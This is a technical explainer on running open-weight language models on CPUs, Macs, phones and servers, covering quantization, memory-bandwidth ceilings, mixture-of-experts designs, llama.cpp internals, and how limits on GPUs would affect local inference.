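# Running open-weight language models on CPUs, Macs and phones, and what limits on GPUs could achieve

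## What decides which models a machine can run, and how fast

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Alibaba's Qwen models, Moonshot's Kimi and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. Unlike services such as Claude or Gemini, a downloaded model runs on the user's own machine, offline if the user likes, and the developer can no longer withdraw it. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. Training is the separate, far more expensive process that sets the weights.

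The standard tool for inference is a discrete GPU, a graphics processor with its own memory, on a card or module separate from the computer's main processor (the CPU). The United States already limits exports of the most powerful ones. If governments went further and restricted discrete GPUs in general, people could still run some open-weight models on ordinary PCs, Macs and phones. How strong a model a machine can run, and how fast, depends mostly on how much memory it has, how many gigabytes a second its processor can read from that memory (the memory bandwidth), and how many arithmetic operations a second it can perform.

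### Tokens, weights and quantization

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Software splits the text into tokens and gives each a number. The model calculates from this sequence which token is likely to come next. The software adds that token to the end, and the model runs again. An answer of 300 tokens takes about 300 runs.

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it calculates with. Developers usually publish them at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, so a billion parameters occupy 2 GB. The running example below is Qwen3.6-27B, which Alibaba released in April 2026. Its 27 billion parameters occupy 54 GB at 16 bits.

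Few home computers have 54 GB to spare, so most people who run models locally use quantized versions. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. A typical 4-bit format uses about 4.5 bits per weight, because each small block of weights also needs a scaling factor. At that rate the 27-billion-parameter model needs 27 billion × 4.5 ÷ 8 bytes, or about 15 GB. Local AI Master's *Qwen 3.6 27B* lists a larger size, about 17 GB, for the popular Q4_K_M format, which works out to 5 bits per weight. That format is the default in Ollama, a widely used program for running models at home, and according to *GreenBench* (Kannan, Firke and colleagues, 2026), download statistics suggest that most users keep it. Using far fewer bits is possible but unattractive. TerminalBytes' *Run Qwen3.8 27B locally* (2026) uses the heading "brain damage, measured" for its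 test results from a 1-bit version of a later Qwen model.

The weights have to be in memory because the processor reads them again for every token, and reading them from disk each time would be too slow. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, give a ballpark read speed of 4 GB/s for a flash storage card. At that speed, even the 15 GB version would take almost four seconds per token. Memory capacity is therefore the first limit, and a hard one. Android Authority's *NVIDIA RTX Spark explained* puts gpt-oss-120B at around 80 GB and Google's models for phones at under 4 GB.

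### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

Qwen3.6-27B is a dense model, meaning it uses all 27 billion parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into parallel blocks called experts, and a small routing layer picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 256 experts. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters, and developers often put both the total and active counts in the model's name. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active.

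A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model must also store all its parameters, because the next token may need any expert, but it reads and computes with only the active ones. *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (2026) gives equations in which sparsity affects the term for storage but not the terms for work per token. The design has both benefits and drawbacks for a data center, and Ma and Patterson complain that it increases memory and communication needs, but it is close to ideal for a home machine with plenty of slow memory.

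Total size is a poor guide to quality here. In *Qwen 3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development*, Migdał (2026) tried both Qwen3.6 models and recommends the dense one as slower but more powerful, even though it takes up less disk space. BatiAI's *Qwen3.6 27B GGUF* repeats Alibaba's report that the dense 27B model matches or beats the company's own earlier 397-billion-parameter model (17 billion active) on major tests of agentic coding. This is a developer's comparison on one kind of task, but it suggests that a hardware limit that prevents people from running today's 400-billion-parameter model may not prevent them from running an equally capable model next year.

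### Prefill and decode

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens together. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. Both phases need roughly the same arithmetic per token, but in prefill the processor can use each weight it fetches from memory for many tokens.

For every token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. During decode, the processor fetches a 16-bit weight (2 bytes) and performs those two operations, so it does one operation per byte. During prefill of a 1,000-token prompt, it can fetch the weight once and apply it to all 1,000 tokens, so it does 1,000 operations per byte. In practice, other memory traffic narrows the gap. For Qwen3, *FengHuang* (2025) reports that decode needs roughly 100 times more bytes per operation than prefill.

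Computer architects describe the consequence with the roofline model, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to both phases:

attainable speed = min(P, B × I)

A processor has a peak arithmetic speed, P, and a memory bandwidth, B, and a task requires some number of operations per byte, I. When I is below P ÷ B, memory bandwidth limits the speed and the arithmetic units are partly idle. Above that crossover point, the limit is arithmetic speed.

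A phone makes a good example because its chip contains three processors that share the same memory. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (Cai, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured recent Qualcomm chips and found about 0.5 trillion operations a second on the CPU, around 4 trillion on the GPU and over 15 trillion on the neural processor (NPU), which is built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. The CPU and GPU read main memory at 57–60 GB/s, the NPU at only 39.7 GB/s. Dividing arithmetic speed by memory speed puts the crossover near 9 operations per byte for the CPU, 70 for the GPU and 380 for the NPU. (The three arithmetic figures use different number formats, so the comparison is rough.) Decode with 4.5-bit weights needs only about 3.6 operations per byte, so even the CPU can do the arithmetic faster than memory can supply the weights. The NPU's thirtyfold advantage over the CPU in arithmetic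 therefore doesn't speed up decode, but it does help with prefill.

Prefill is also where a machine without a strong GPU feels slow. The number of operations is roughly 2 × parameters × prompt tokens. *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (Yemets, Yaroshevych and colleagues, 2026) tested Apple machines on conversations chosen to resemble local chat and tool use, with prompts averaging 1,776 tokens and answers of about 54–62. A prompt of that length takes a dense 27B model about 96 trillion operations. A 16-core desktop CPU that does 64 operations per core per clock cycle at 4.5 GHz reaches about 4.6 trillion a second, so it would need 21 seconds before the first word appeared. A GPU sustaining 200 trillion a second would need half a second. Software can shorten the wait by keeping the results for text it has already processed. In one conversation with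 Qwen3-4B in the same paper, this cut the running time of the ninth turn by 57%.

Prefill can be limited by memory bandwidth instead of compute. *SPAD* (2025) shows in simulations of data-center chips that this happens with very short prompts, because prefill then reuses too little of the data it loads. *FengHuang* finds that growing sparsity is also pushing prefill toward the memory limit. For one person chatting with one model, though, compute still limits prefill and memory bandwidth limits decode.

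### The decode ceiling

If the processor must read every active weight once per token, nothing it does can make decode faster than memory delivers those weights. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) writes the minimum time per token as the bytes of weights plus the bytes of stored context, divided by peak bandwidth. Turned upside down, this gives the decode ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ B ÷ (W + K)

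W is the weights read per token, and K is the KV cache, a store of earlier results described in the next subsection. For short texts, K is small enough to ignore.

Three machines show what the formula implies. For a desktop PC with a current AMD processor, AMD specifies two channels of DDR5-5600 memory, each of which moves 8 bytes 5,600 million times a second, for a total of 89.6 GB/s. Apple (2026) rates the memory bandwidth of a Mac Studio with the M5 Ultra chip at 1.2 TB/s, or 1,200 GB/s. For the GeForce RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition* lists a 512-bit connection to memory at 28 gigabits a second per line, which comes to 1,792 GB/s.

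| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | 27B dense at 16 bits (54 GB) | 27B dense at 4.5 bits (15 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop CPU, two channels | up to 256 GB | 89.6 GB/s | fits; at most 1.7 tokens/s | fits; at most 6 tokens/s |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | up to 512 GB | 1,200 GB/s | fits; at most 22 tokens/s | fits; at most 80 tokens/s |
| GeForce RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | does not fit | fits; at most 119 tokens/s |

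Six tokens a second is about the pace of careful reading, which is usable for chat but tedious when the model must generate long reasoning before it answers. The gaming card is twenty times faster if the model fits in its memory, but loses most of that advantage if it doesn't. For example, if the card holds 30 GB of the 16-bit version and the other 24 GB stays in the PC's main memory for the CPU to process, each token takes 0.017 seconds on the card plus 0.27 seconds on the CPU. Together they can generate at most 3.5 tokens a second.

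Slow machines gain more from mixture-of-experts models than from any other factor. At 4.5 bits, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B takes up almost 20 GB but reads only about 1.7 GB per token, so the ceiling on the same desktop CPU rises from 6 tokens a second to 53. The 397-billion-parameter Qwen takes up about 223 GB and reads 9.6 GB per token. It could fit in a fully equipped desktop PC, with a ceiling of 9 tokens a second at the full 89.6 GB/s, and in the largest Mac, with a ceiling of 125. However, AMD rates the PC's memory at 5,600 million transfers a second with two modules and 3,600 million with four, so filling all four slots adds capacity but cuts bandwidth by about a third. Some models are too large for any of these machines. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need close to 1,600 GB at 4.5 bits, which is more than the combined memory of three of the largest Macs.

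Real machines fall short of these upper bounds by an amount that depends on the software and the chip. Moving from 16 bits to 4.5 cuts the bytes per token by a factor of about 3.6. But when Yemets and colleagues moved Qwen3-4B from 16 bits to 4 on an M2 Pro Mac, decoding sped up by a factor of only 2.7.

Speculative decoding can exceed the ceiling because it produces more than one token per reading of the weights. A faster method guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them in a single pass. Published tests, mainly on Nvidia server GPUs, report speedups of two to six times. Yemets and colleagues tried six versions on two Macs, and all six lowered overall speed because drafting and checking took more time than the accepted guesses saved. For now, the simple ceiling is a fair guide to the speed a single user of such a machine can expect.

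### The KV cache

To choose the next token, a transformer (the network design behind nearly all these models) compares the current position with earlier ones. It would be wasteful to recompute the earlier positions each time, so the software keeps two sets of numbers for each, known as keys and values. This is the KV cache. For a model whose layers all look back over the entire text, its size is:

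2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 stands for keys and values, and the heads are parallel units that make the comparison, each with a fixed number of dimensions. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, each with 8 KV heads of 128 dimensions, and stores each number in 2 bytes, so each token takes 144 KiB. Yemets and colleagues report totals of 144 MiB at 1,024 tokens and 4,608 MiB at 32,768.

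The second figure is about twice the size of the model's weights, which take up about 2.25 GB at 4.5 bits per weight. A long text therefore uses more memory and also slows decode, which has to read the cache as well as the weights. On the desktop CPU above, the ceiling for Qwen3-4B drops from 40 tokens a second with an almost empty cache to 13 with 32,768 tokens in it. Users want to work with long texts, and Atomic Chat's *Qwen3.6 27B GGUF* lists a maximum of 262,144 tokens for the larger Qwen, enough for a sizeable body of program code.

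Some models are designed to need a smaller cache. In Gemma-3-4B, a Google model similar in size to Qwen3-4B, only 5 of the 34 layers use the whole text, while the others use only the latest 1,024 tokens. Its cache therefore grows to 756 MiB at 32,768 tokens. Granite-4.0-H-Micro needs 293 MiB at the same length because it replaces most of its attention layers with layers that keep a fixed-size summary. These savings help small machines most, because they have the least memory and bandwidth.

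### Four kinds of hardware

The machines in this comparison make different trades among capacity, bandwidth and arithmetic.

| Type | Example | Memory | Bandwidth | Trillion operations/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete GPU | GeForce RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 3,352 (4-bit) |
| CPU | AMD desktop processor | up to 256 GB | 89.6 GB/s | about 5 (32-bit, estimated) |
| Unified-memory chip | Apple M5 Ultra | up to 512 GB | 1,200 GB/s | no absolute figure from Apple |
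| Unified-memory chip | Nvidia RTX Spark | up to 128 GB | up to 300 GB/s | about 1,000 (4-bit) |
| Phone chip | Recent Qualcomm chips | 16 GB | 57–60 GB/s (NPU 39.7) | 0.5 CPU, 4 GPU, over 15 NPU |

Ordinary inference gets only a fraction of the RTX 5090's figure in the arithmetic column. That figure, from NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* specifications, is for 4-bit numbers and counts operations that the chip can skip when half the weights are zero. The Decoder's *Nvidia pitches RTX Spark as the chip that finally makes local AI* gives the same warning about the RTX Spark. The RTX 5090 still leads by a wide margin in arithmetic and by a smaller one in bandwidth, but it has little memory for its price. When the card came back into stock at the online retailer Newegg, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* put the cheapest air-cooled versions at three times list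 price or more.

A CPU's memory, by contrast, is large, cheap to extend and slow. Unified memory lies in between. The CPU, GPU and neural processor all read one pool directly, so the GPU can use nearly all the machine's memory without moving data across a cable or slot. Bandwidth varies widely among unified-memory machines. Apple's M6, the chip in the current Mac mini, reads up to 32 GB at 170 GB/s, which caps the 4.5-bit 27B model at 11 tokens a second. The M5 Max, at 614 GB/s according to Apple's *Mac Studio* specifications, allows up to 41. A phone has about two-thirds of a desktop CPU's bandwidth, but the same 27B model, at 15 GB, would fill its entire memory and leave no room for the operating system, so models of a few billion parameters are the realistic size for phones.

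### A Mac has a GPU too

Macs run language models on a GPU that is integrated rather than discrete, meaning that it sits in the same chip or package as the CPU and shares the CPU's memory. The M5 Ultra's GPU has up to 80 cores. When TerminalBytes tested a Mac Studio with an older M3 Ultra, the GPU ran at 100% and drew 64 watts during generation, while the CPU drew 6 watts.

A restriction on "GPUs" would cover every Mac, practically every smartphone, and the AMD desktop processor above, which includes two small graphics cores for driving a screen, while a restriction on discrete GPUs would cover none of them. A drafter could choose either wording in good faith to pursue the same goal.

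Manufacturers are also making integrated and discrete GPUs harder to tell apart. In 2026 Nvidia introduced the RTX Spark for Windows laptops and small desktops, which combines a CPU, a GPU and up to 128 GB of unified memory in one package. The GPU has 6,144 shader cores, which HotHardware's *NVIDIA Officially Enters PC Market* compares with the discrete GeForce RTX 5070. It is on its own piece of silicon, connected to the CPU's by a fast bridge. Android Authority calls the GPU integrated, and it is under the definition used here. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia unveils RTX Spark Superchip at Computex 2026*, Nvidia aims the RTX Spark at models of 120 billion parameters, far more than an RTX 5090 can hold. The RTX Spark has a sixth of the RTX 5090's memory bandwidth, so the RTX 5090 should decode about six times as fast when a model fits on both.

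### Batching

So far one person has been waiting for one answer. A company that serves many customers can do much better with the same hardware, because one reading of the weights can serve every request in progress. This is batching. If b requests run together, and each has its own KV cache of size K, then as long as the arithmetic keeps up the ceiling on total output is:

tokens per second ≤ b × B ÷ (W + b × K)

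On the 1,200 GB/s Mac, Qwen3-4B at 4.5 bits, with 1,024 tokens of text per request, can generate at most about 500 tokens a second for a single request. With 32 requests together, the ceiling on the total is about 5,400, nearly eleven times as much, and each user gets up to 170. The gains then taper off because each request needs its own cache, so the total amount of cache to read grows with the batch. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* points out that reading the caches stays limited by bandwidth at any batch size. The rest of the work in decode moves toward the arithmetic limit as the batch grows. In the *SPAD* simulations, chips specialized for decode fell behind Nvidia's H100, a standard data-center GPU, at a batch size of 256.

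Data centers gain most from batching because they have enough simultaneous users to keep batches full and GPUs with enough spare arithmetic capacity to process large ones. They also have faster memory. In Ma and Patterson's comparison, one stack of HBM4, the high-bandwidth memory in new data-center GPUs, delivers 1,638 GB/s, while a DDR5 module of the kind in a desktop PC delivers 51 GB/s. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has eight HBM4 stacks. Large operators can also run prefill and decode on different servers, each suited to its phase. A laptop user with a single conversation open has none of these advantages and must wait for a full read of the weights for every token.

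Individuals can use batching too, not only companies. Someone who wants ten thousand short texts rather than one conversation can run dozens of requests at once on a single Mac or gaming card, so for them the maximum batched speed is the limit that matters.

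## llama.cpp: language models on an ordinary computer's CPU

Most popular programs for running language models at home use llama.cpp, a free C++ library and set of tools. Georgi Gerganov released the first version on March 10, 2023, two weeks after Meta announced LLaMA, the first of its Llama models. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) reports that LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on many benchmarks at about a tenth of the size, but that Meta's own code for running it was written for computers with an Nvidia GPU.

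Gerganov already had most of what he needed to run LLaMA without a GPU. In late 2022 he had started GGML, a library for neural-network arithmetic, and used it to run OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper on ordinary computers. llama.cpp did the same for LLaMA, using 4-bit weights so that the 7-billion-parameter version would fit in a normal laptop's memory. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, quotes the original README, where Gerganov wrote that the main goal was to run the model on a MacBook and admitted that the program was "hacked in an evening".

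Other developers soon built easier-to-use programs on top of llama.cpp. Ollama, which appeared in July 2023, downloads a model by name and starts it with a single command. By July 2026 it had nearly 9 million users. LM Studio offers similar features in a desktop window.

### The project in late 2026

llama.cpp reached version 1.1.0 on November 26, 2026, after the developers of llama.cpp switched to conventional version numbers. By March 2026, as Lee and colleagues count, it had 17 backends (sets of routines for a particular kind of hardware) and supported 104 families of models. Chinese companies accounted for 36 of the model architectures, twice as many as large American technology companies. The companies that release models seldom write this support themselves. Across 69 model families, the median developer contributed no code at all, and Gerganov's team and outside volunteers did most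 of the work.

Code changes to llama.cpp for GPUs and other accelerators have outnumbered those for CPUs in every quarter after the first. Of the downloads of ready-made versions, 24.3% are for Nvidia hardware, 8.7% for Apple's and 6.3% for Huawei's AI chips. Someone who lost access to one kind of hardware could therefore move to another and keep the same program and often the same model file.

In February 2026, Gerganov and the core team became employees of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. llama.cpp's code stayed under the MIT license, which lets anyone copy and change it. Willison thinks Hugging Face has been a good steward of open-source software. Lee and colleagues are more worried, because one company now hosts the models, maintains the usual route for converting them and employs the people who decide what goes into llama.cpp.

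That concentration might also interest governments, since Hugging Face would be easier to regulate than millions of computers. Pressure on the company could slow the spread of new models but would do little about copies that people already have. Llama.cpp itself would be even harder to recall. Google, for example, keeps a copy in the source code of Android Studio, its tool for writing phone apps.

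### One prompt through the program

To run Qwen3.6-27B on a desktop PC with no discrete GPU, a user first needs the model as a GGUF file, the format that llama.cpp introduced in August 2023. The Q4_K_M version that Willison downloaded is 16.8 GB. The file starts with a short header, then metadata describing the model's design, token vocabulary and maximum text length. A list of the weight matrices follows, with the name, dimensions, number format and position of each. The rest of the file is the weights. Because one file holds everything, the user doesn't need the developer's original software.

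llama.cpp normally maps this file into memory instead of copying it. The operating system assigns addresses to the file's contents and fetches each part from disk when the processor first touches it. If the user closes the program and starts it again, much of the file is usually still in memory and the model loads almost at once. Mapping also allows a model larger than the machine's memory to start, but the operating system must then keep fetching weights from disk, and generation slows to the seconds per token calculated in the previous section.

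On this PC, the program then picks the CPU backend, which has versions of its routines for different generations of processor. The program splits the question into tokens, using the vocabulary from the file, and passes them through the model's layers. Nearly all the work is multiplying weight matrices by activations, the intermediate numbers that represent the text.

The weights stay packed in memory. The processor loads a small group of 4-bit weights, unpacks them in its registers, multiplies them and moves on to the next group. If the program expanded all the weights to 16 bits before it started, they would fill 54 GB again and take three times as long to read.

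Unpacking adds work, which CPUs handle with vector instructions that apply one operation to many numbers at once. On x86 chips from Intel and AMD, AVX2 instructions process 256 bits at a time, enough for 32 numbers of 8 bits each, and AVX-512 processes twice as many. Arm chips have Neon, which is 128 bits wide. Newer processors of both types also have instructions that multiply 8-bit integers and add up the products in groups of four. *Pushing the Envelope of LLM Inference with Ultra-Low-Bit Quantized Models* (Georganas, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the x86 version has four times the throughput of 32-bit arithmetic. Some server CPUs also have matrix units.

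Georganas and colleagues at Intel describe their own routine for 2-bit weights, which unpacks them with few instructions. One AVX2 instruction loads 128 weights. Seven more (a shift, two masks and four table lookups) spread them over four registers as 8-bit numbers, and another four multiply them by the activations. The routine relies on shuffling the weights into a convenient order beforehand, which is possible because they never change during inference.

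### How 32 weights share a scale

Q4_0, llama.cpp's simplest 4-bit format, divides each matrix into blocks of 32 weights. Four bits can represent the whole numbers from −8 to 7, so each block also needs a scale, a 16-bit number that converts those integers back into weights. Take a made-up block in which the weight farthest from zero is −0.80. A scale of 0.10 maps it to −8. Five of the 32 weights might then look like this:

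| Original weight | Divided by 0.10 | Stored integer | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | −8.0 | −8 | −0.80 |
| 0.71 | 7.1 | 7 | 0.70 |
| −0.47 | −4.7 | −5 | −0.50 |
| 0.23 | 2.3 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 |

The block takes up 32 × 4 bits for the integers and 16 bits for the scale, or 144 bits in all. That is 4.5 bits per weight, and it shrinks the whole block from 64 bytes to 18.

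Small blocks limit the rounding error caused by unusually large weights. If a whole matrix shared one scale and contained a single weight of −8.0, the scale would have to be 1.0, and the five weights above would be rounded to −1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. With separate blocks, the large weight makes the rounding coarser only for the 31 others in its block.

The scale also makes the multiplication cheap. The software rounds the activations to 8-bit integers for the duration of the operation, with a scale of their own. For each block it then calculates:

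sum of (weight × activation) ≈ s × t × sum of (q × p)

Here q and p are the stored integers for the weights and activations, and s and t are their scales. The processor does 32 integer multiplications, which are fast, and applies the scales once at the end.

Weights are not always spread evenly around zero, so a related format, Q4_1, stores a minimum as well as a scale for each block, which raises the size to 5 bits per weight. The later K formats get the same benefit in less space by compressing the scales too. Q4_K groups 256 weights into a super-block of eight smaller blocks. Each small block has a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit minimum, and the super-block has two 16-bit numbers that the software uses to reconstruct the scales and minimums. This takes 1,152 bits for 256 weights, or 4.5 bits each, the same as Q4_0.

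### What the smaller formats cost in accuracy

Some matrices are more sensitive to rounding than others, so most GGUF files mix formats. Q4_K_M uses Q4_K for most matrices and the 6-bit Q6_K for some of the more sensitive ones. The M stands for medium. Some formats also have small (S) and large (L) variants, which balance file size and accuracy differently.

Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, converted Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into 13 of these formats and tested each on the same five benchmarks. The table shows seven results, with bits per weight calculated from the file sizes. GSM8K is a set of multi-step school math problems. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts sample text, so lower is better.

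| Format | Bits per weight | GSM8K (%) | Average of five tests (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 16 | 77.6 | 69.5 | 7.32 |
| Q8_0 | 8.5 | 77.5 | 69.4 | 7.33 |
| Q5_0 | 5.6 | 79.1 | 69.9 | 7.43 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.9 | 77.4 | 69.2 | 7.56 |
| Q4_0 | 4.6 | 75.7 | 68.0 | 7.74 |
| Q3_K_M | 4.0 | 73.2 | 68.1 | 7.96 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.6 | 68.3 | 65.5 | 8.96 |

GSM8K has about 1,300 questions, so differences of a point or two may be chance. That probably explains why Q5_0 scores higher than the original. Q4_K_M's loss is also small enough to be chance, and the format shrinks the file by 69% with no clear effect on any of the five tests. The nine-point drop at Q3_K_S is too large to be chance, and it mostly affects arithmetic. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, drop by less than a point.

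These results come from one fairly small model released in 2024, and the benchmarks mostly need short answers. A newer model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, so small errors have more chances to accumulate. Kurt cites earlier work that found very low-bit formats especially risky for long reasoning. For everyday use, though, the 4-bit file that most people download performs much like the developer's original model.

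llama.cpp also has 2-bit formats. Rounding a finished model that far usually does serious harm, but developers can get much better results by training a model with the rounding already in place, so that its weights adapt. Georganas and colleagues, in a paper they have since revised, put models of this kind within 5–10% of their full-precision counterparts. Their main example is Bonsai 27B, a version of Qwen3.6-27B in which every weight is −1, 0 or +1 times a scale. They report accuracy within about 5% of the original and a file nine times smaller, or about 6 GB. On the desktop CPU from the previous section, that would raise the decode ceiling from 6 tokens a second to about 15. The catch is that somebody has to do the extra training. Anyone can turn a downloaded model into Q4_K_M on their own computer, but not into this.

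Using fewer bits per weight doesn't always increase speed, because unpacking the weights can become the slowest step. At 2 bits, memory that delivers 100 GB/s supplies 400 billion weights a second. In the Intel team's tests, bitnet.cpp, a program written specially for 2-bit models, ran them more slowly than the best CPU software ran 4-bit models. The team's own 2-bit routines were up to 2.2 times faster than bitnet.cpp and up to seven times faster than 16-bit inference, against a theoretical maximum of eight.

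### How fast a CPU is in practice

In a January 2025 benchmark, llama.cpp ran three models on the 16-core AMD Ryzen 9 5950X, a good but aging desktop chip. All three used the 8-bit Q8_0 format and ran on the CPU alone. Speeds are in tokens per second.

| Model | Parameters | Generating 128 tokens | Reading a 512-token prompt | Reading a 2,048-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 | 8 billion, dense | 6.0 | 48 | 48 |
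| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 7 billion, dense | 6.3 | 48 | 48 |
| Granite 3.0 | 3 billion, 0.8 billion active | 44 | 223 | 208 |

The models are old, but speed depends on a model's size and design, not its age. At 6 tokens a second, the dense 8B model reads about 48 GB of weights a second. That is close to the 51 GB/s that the chip's two channels of DDR4 memory deliver at AMD's rated speed, so the decode ceiling predicts the speed well here. A current desktop with DDR5 memory and a Q4_K_M file would have a ceiling of about 18 tokens a second. The mixture-of-experts model has a tenth as many active parameters as the dense 8B model and generates text seven times as fast, which is comfortable to use even on this machine.

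More cores would not have sped up generation much. Kurt ran an 8B model of the same design, also in Q8_0, on a server with 96 cores and got 5 tokens a second, slightly less than the desktop. The server had far more total memory bandwidth, so the most likely explanation is that its two processors were slow to read from each other's memory.

Software makes a larger difference. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) compares llama.cpp with the CPU version of vLLM, a program common in data centers, on one rented server. With a dense 32B model at about 4 bits per weight, llama.cpp generated 4.75 tokens a second, 2.9 times as many as vLLM. Memory bandwidth would limit a desktop with 89.6 GB/s to about 4.5 tokens a second with that model, whatever software it ran.

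The CPU's main weakness is reading prompts. The Ryzen reads 48 tokens a second with the dense 8B model, so a 2,048-token prompt takes 43 seconds before the first word appears. That speed is about 0.8 trillion operations a second, far below the newer chip's theoretical peak used in the previous section. At this rate, the 21-second wait estimated there for a dense 27B model would become two minutes. A current desktop will probably fall between the two. Having few active parameters helps here too. With a 5-bit version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 32 cores of an AmpereOne server chip read a 2,048-token prompt in 16 seconds.

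Longer prompts are worse than proportionally slow. A hobbyist site, llocalhost's *All Benchmark Results*, has figures for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has about 5 billion active parameters, on an AMD EPYC 7F52. This is a server chip, but it has only 16 cores, like the Ryzen, with more than twice the memory bandwidth of a current desktop. The times fit answers of 500 tokens and the following prompt lengths:

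| Prompt | Reading speed (tokens/s) | Generation speed (tokens/s) | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 63 | 18.6 | 43 seconds |
| 4,000 tokens | 55 | 11.6 | 2 minutes |
| 8,000 tokens | 46.5 | 7.7 | 4 minutes |
| 16,000 tokens | 34.9 | 4.3 | 9.5 minutes |
| 32,000 tokens | – | – | about 27 minutes |

Generation speed falls more than memory bandwidth can explain. At 16,000 tokens, this model's KV cache adds only about a fifth to the data read for each new token, yet generation is four times slower than at 1,000. The calculations that compare each new token with the earlier ones probably cause the extra slowdown, and better software might recover some of the lost speed. A discrete GPU would still be much faster. An Nvidia RTX 4080 running the smaller gpt-oss-20b handled the 16,000-token prompt and the answer in 5 seconds.

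A CPU is therefore good enough for short questions, drafting and translation, as long as the model is small or has few active parameters. In 2024, Willison relayed advice from the programmer Chris Wellons that models above 10 billion parameters probably wouldn't run well on a CPU. That still holds for dense models, but Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and gpt-oss-120b are far larger and quite usable with short prompts. (Wellons also got a 360-million-parameter model running under Windows XP on a laptop from around 2008.) CPUs are much less suited to coding agents, which read tens of thousands of tokens of files and tool output. Even with the results for earlier text saved, the CPU has to process every new file at a few dozen tokens a second.

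Slow generation matters less when nobody is waiting for the answer. At 6 tokens a second, the Ryzen would generate about 520,000 tokens a day with the dense 8B model, and at 44 tokens a second, about 3.8 million with the small mixture-of-experts model. Batching could raise the first figure, though not by the large factors possible on a GPU. The CPU has limited arithmetic capacity to spare, since it processes prompts at 48 tokens a second, only eight times as fast as it generates a single answer.

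## Very large models on server CPUs

A desktop PC holds at most 256 GB of memory, which is too little for the largest open-weight models even at 4 bits. Servers use the same DDR5 memory but can hold a terabyte or more, and a current server processor can read it through twelve channels instead of a desktop's two. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would fit in a large server at 8 bits per parameter, but it would still be too slow, because reading all of it would take about half a second per token. A mixture-of-experts model of that size takes up as much memory, but the processor reads only about 6% of it for each token.

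The usual test cases are DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture. *KTransformers* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that 654 billion of the 671 billion parameters are in routed experts, which the model selects separately for each token. The model has 58 layers with 256 routed experts each and uses eight per layer, or 20.4 billion parameters per token. The other 17 billion are mainly in the attention layers and in shared experts that process every token, so about 37.4 billion parameters are active per token.

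Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference*, ran DeepSeek-R1 on a server with two AMD EPYC 9355 processors, which they describe as low-end for a server. Its 24 memory modules hold 1,152 GB and deliver up to 1,228 GB/s, about 14 times as much as the desktop in the earlier sections. DeepSeek publishes the weights at 8 bits, so the model takes up 671 GB. If the CPUs did all the work, the decode ceiling would be:

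1,228 GB/s ÷ 37.4 GB per token ≈ 33 tokens per second

That is faster than most people read. The harder problem for a server CPU is prefill, which needs arithmetic more than bandwidth.

### Intel's matrix unit

Intel's answer is Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a matrix unit in every core of its Xeon server processors since the fourth generation, code-named Sapphire Rapids. The older AVX-512 instructions work on single rows of numbers. One of them multiplies 32 numbers of 16 bits by 32 others and adds up the products, which makes 64 operations. AMX gives each core eight larger registers called tiles, each with 16 rows of 64 bytes. With 16-bit numbers, a multiplication goes like this:

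1. The core loads a tile of activations, with 32 numbers for each of 16 tokens.
2. It loads a tile of weights, with 32 numbers for each of 16 outputs of the layer.
3. One instruction combines every token with every output and adds the 256 results to running totals in a third tile.
4. The core repeats this for the next 32 numbers, leaving the totals in place, and writes them to memory when it reaches the end of the matrix.

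Step 3 performs 16,384 operations, 256 times as many as the AVX-512 instruction, but it also takes more clock cycles, so the real advantage is smaller. *CoX-MoE* (Son, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the theoretical peak of a Sapphire Rapids processor as about 144 trillion operations a second with AMX, eight times the 18 trillion with AVX-512. Chen and colleagues calculate a lower peak with AMX, 73.7 trillion, for their 36-core Sapphire Rapids processor.

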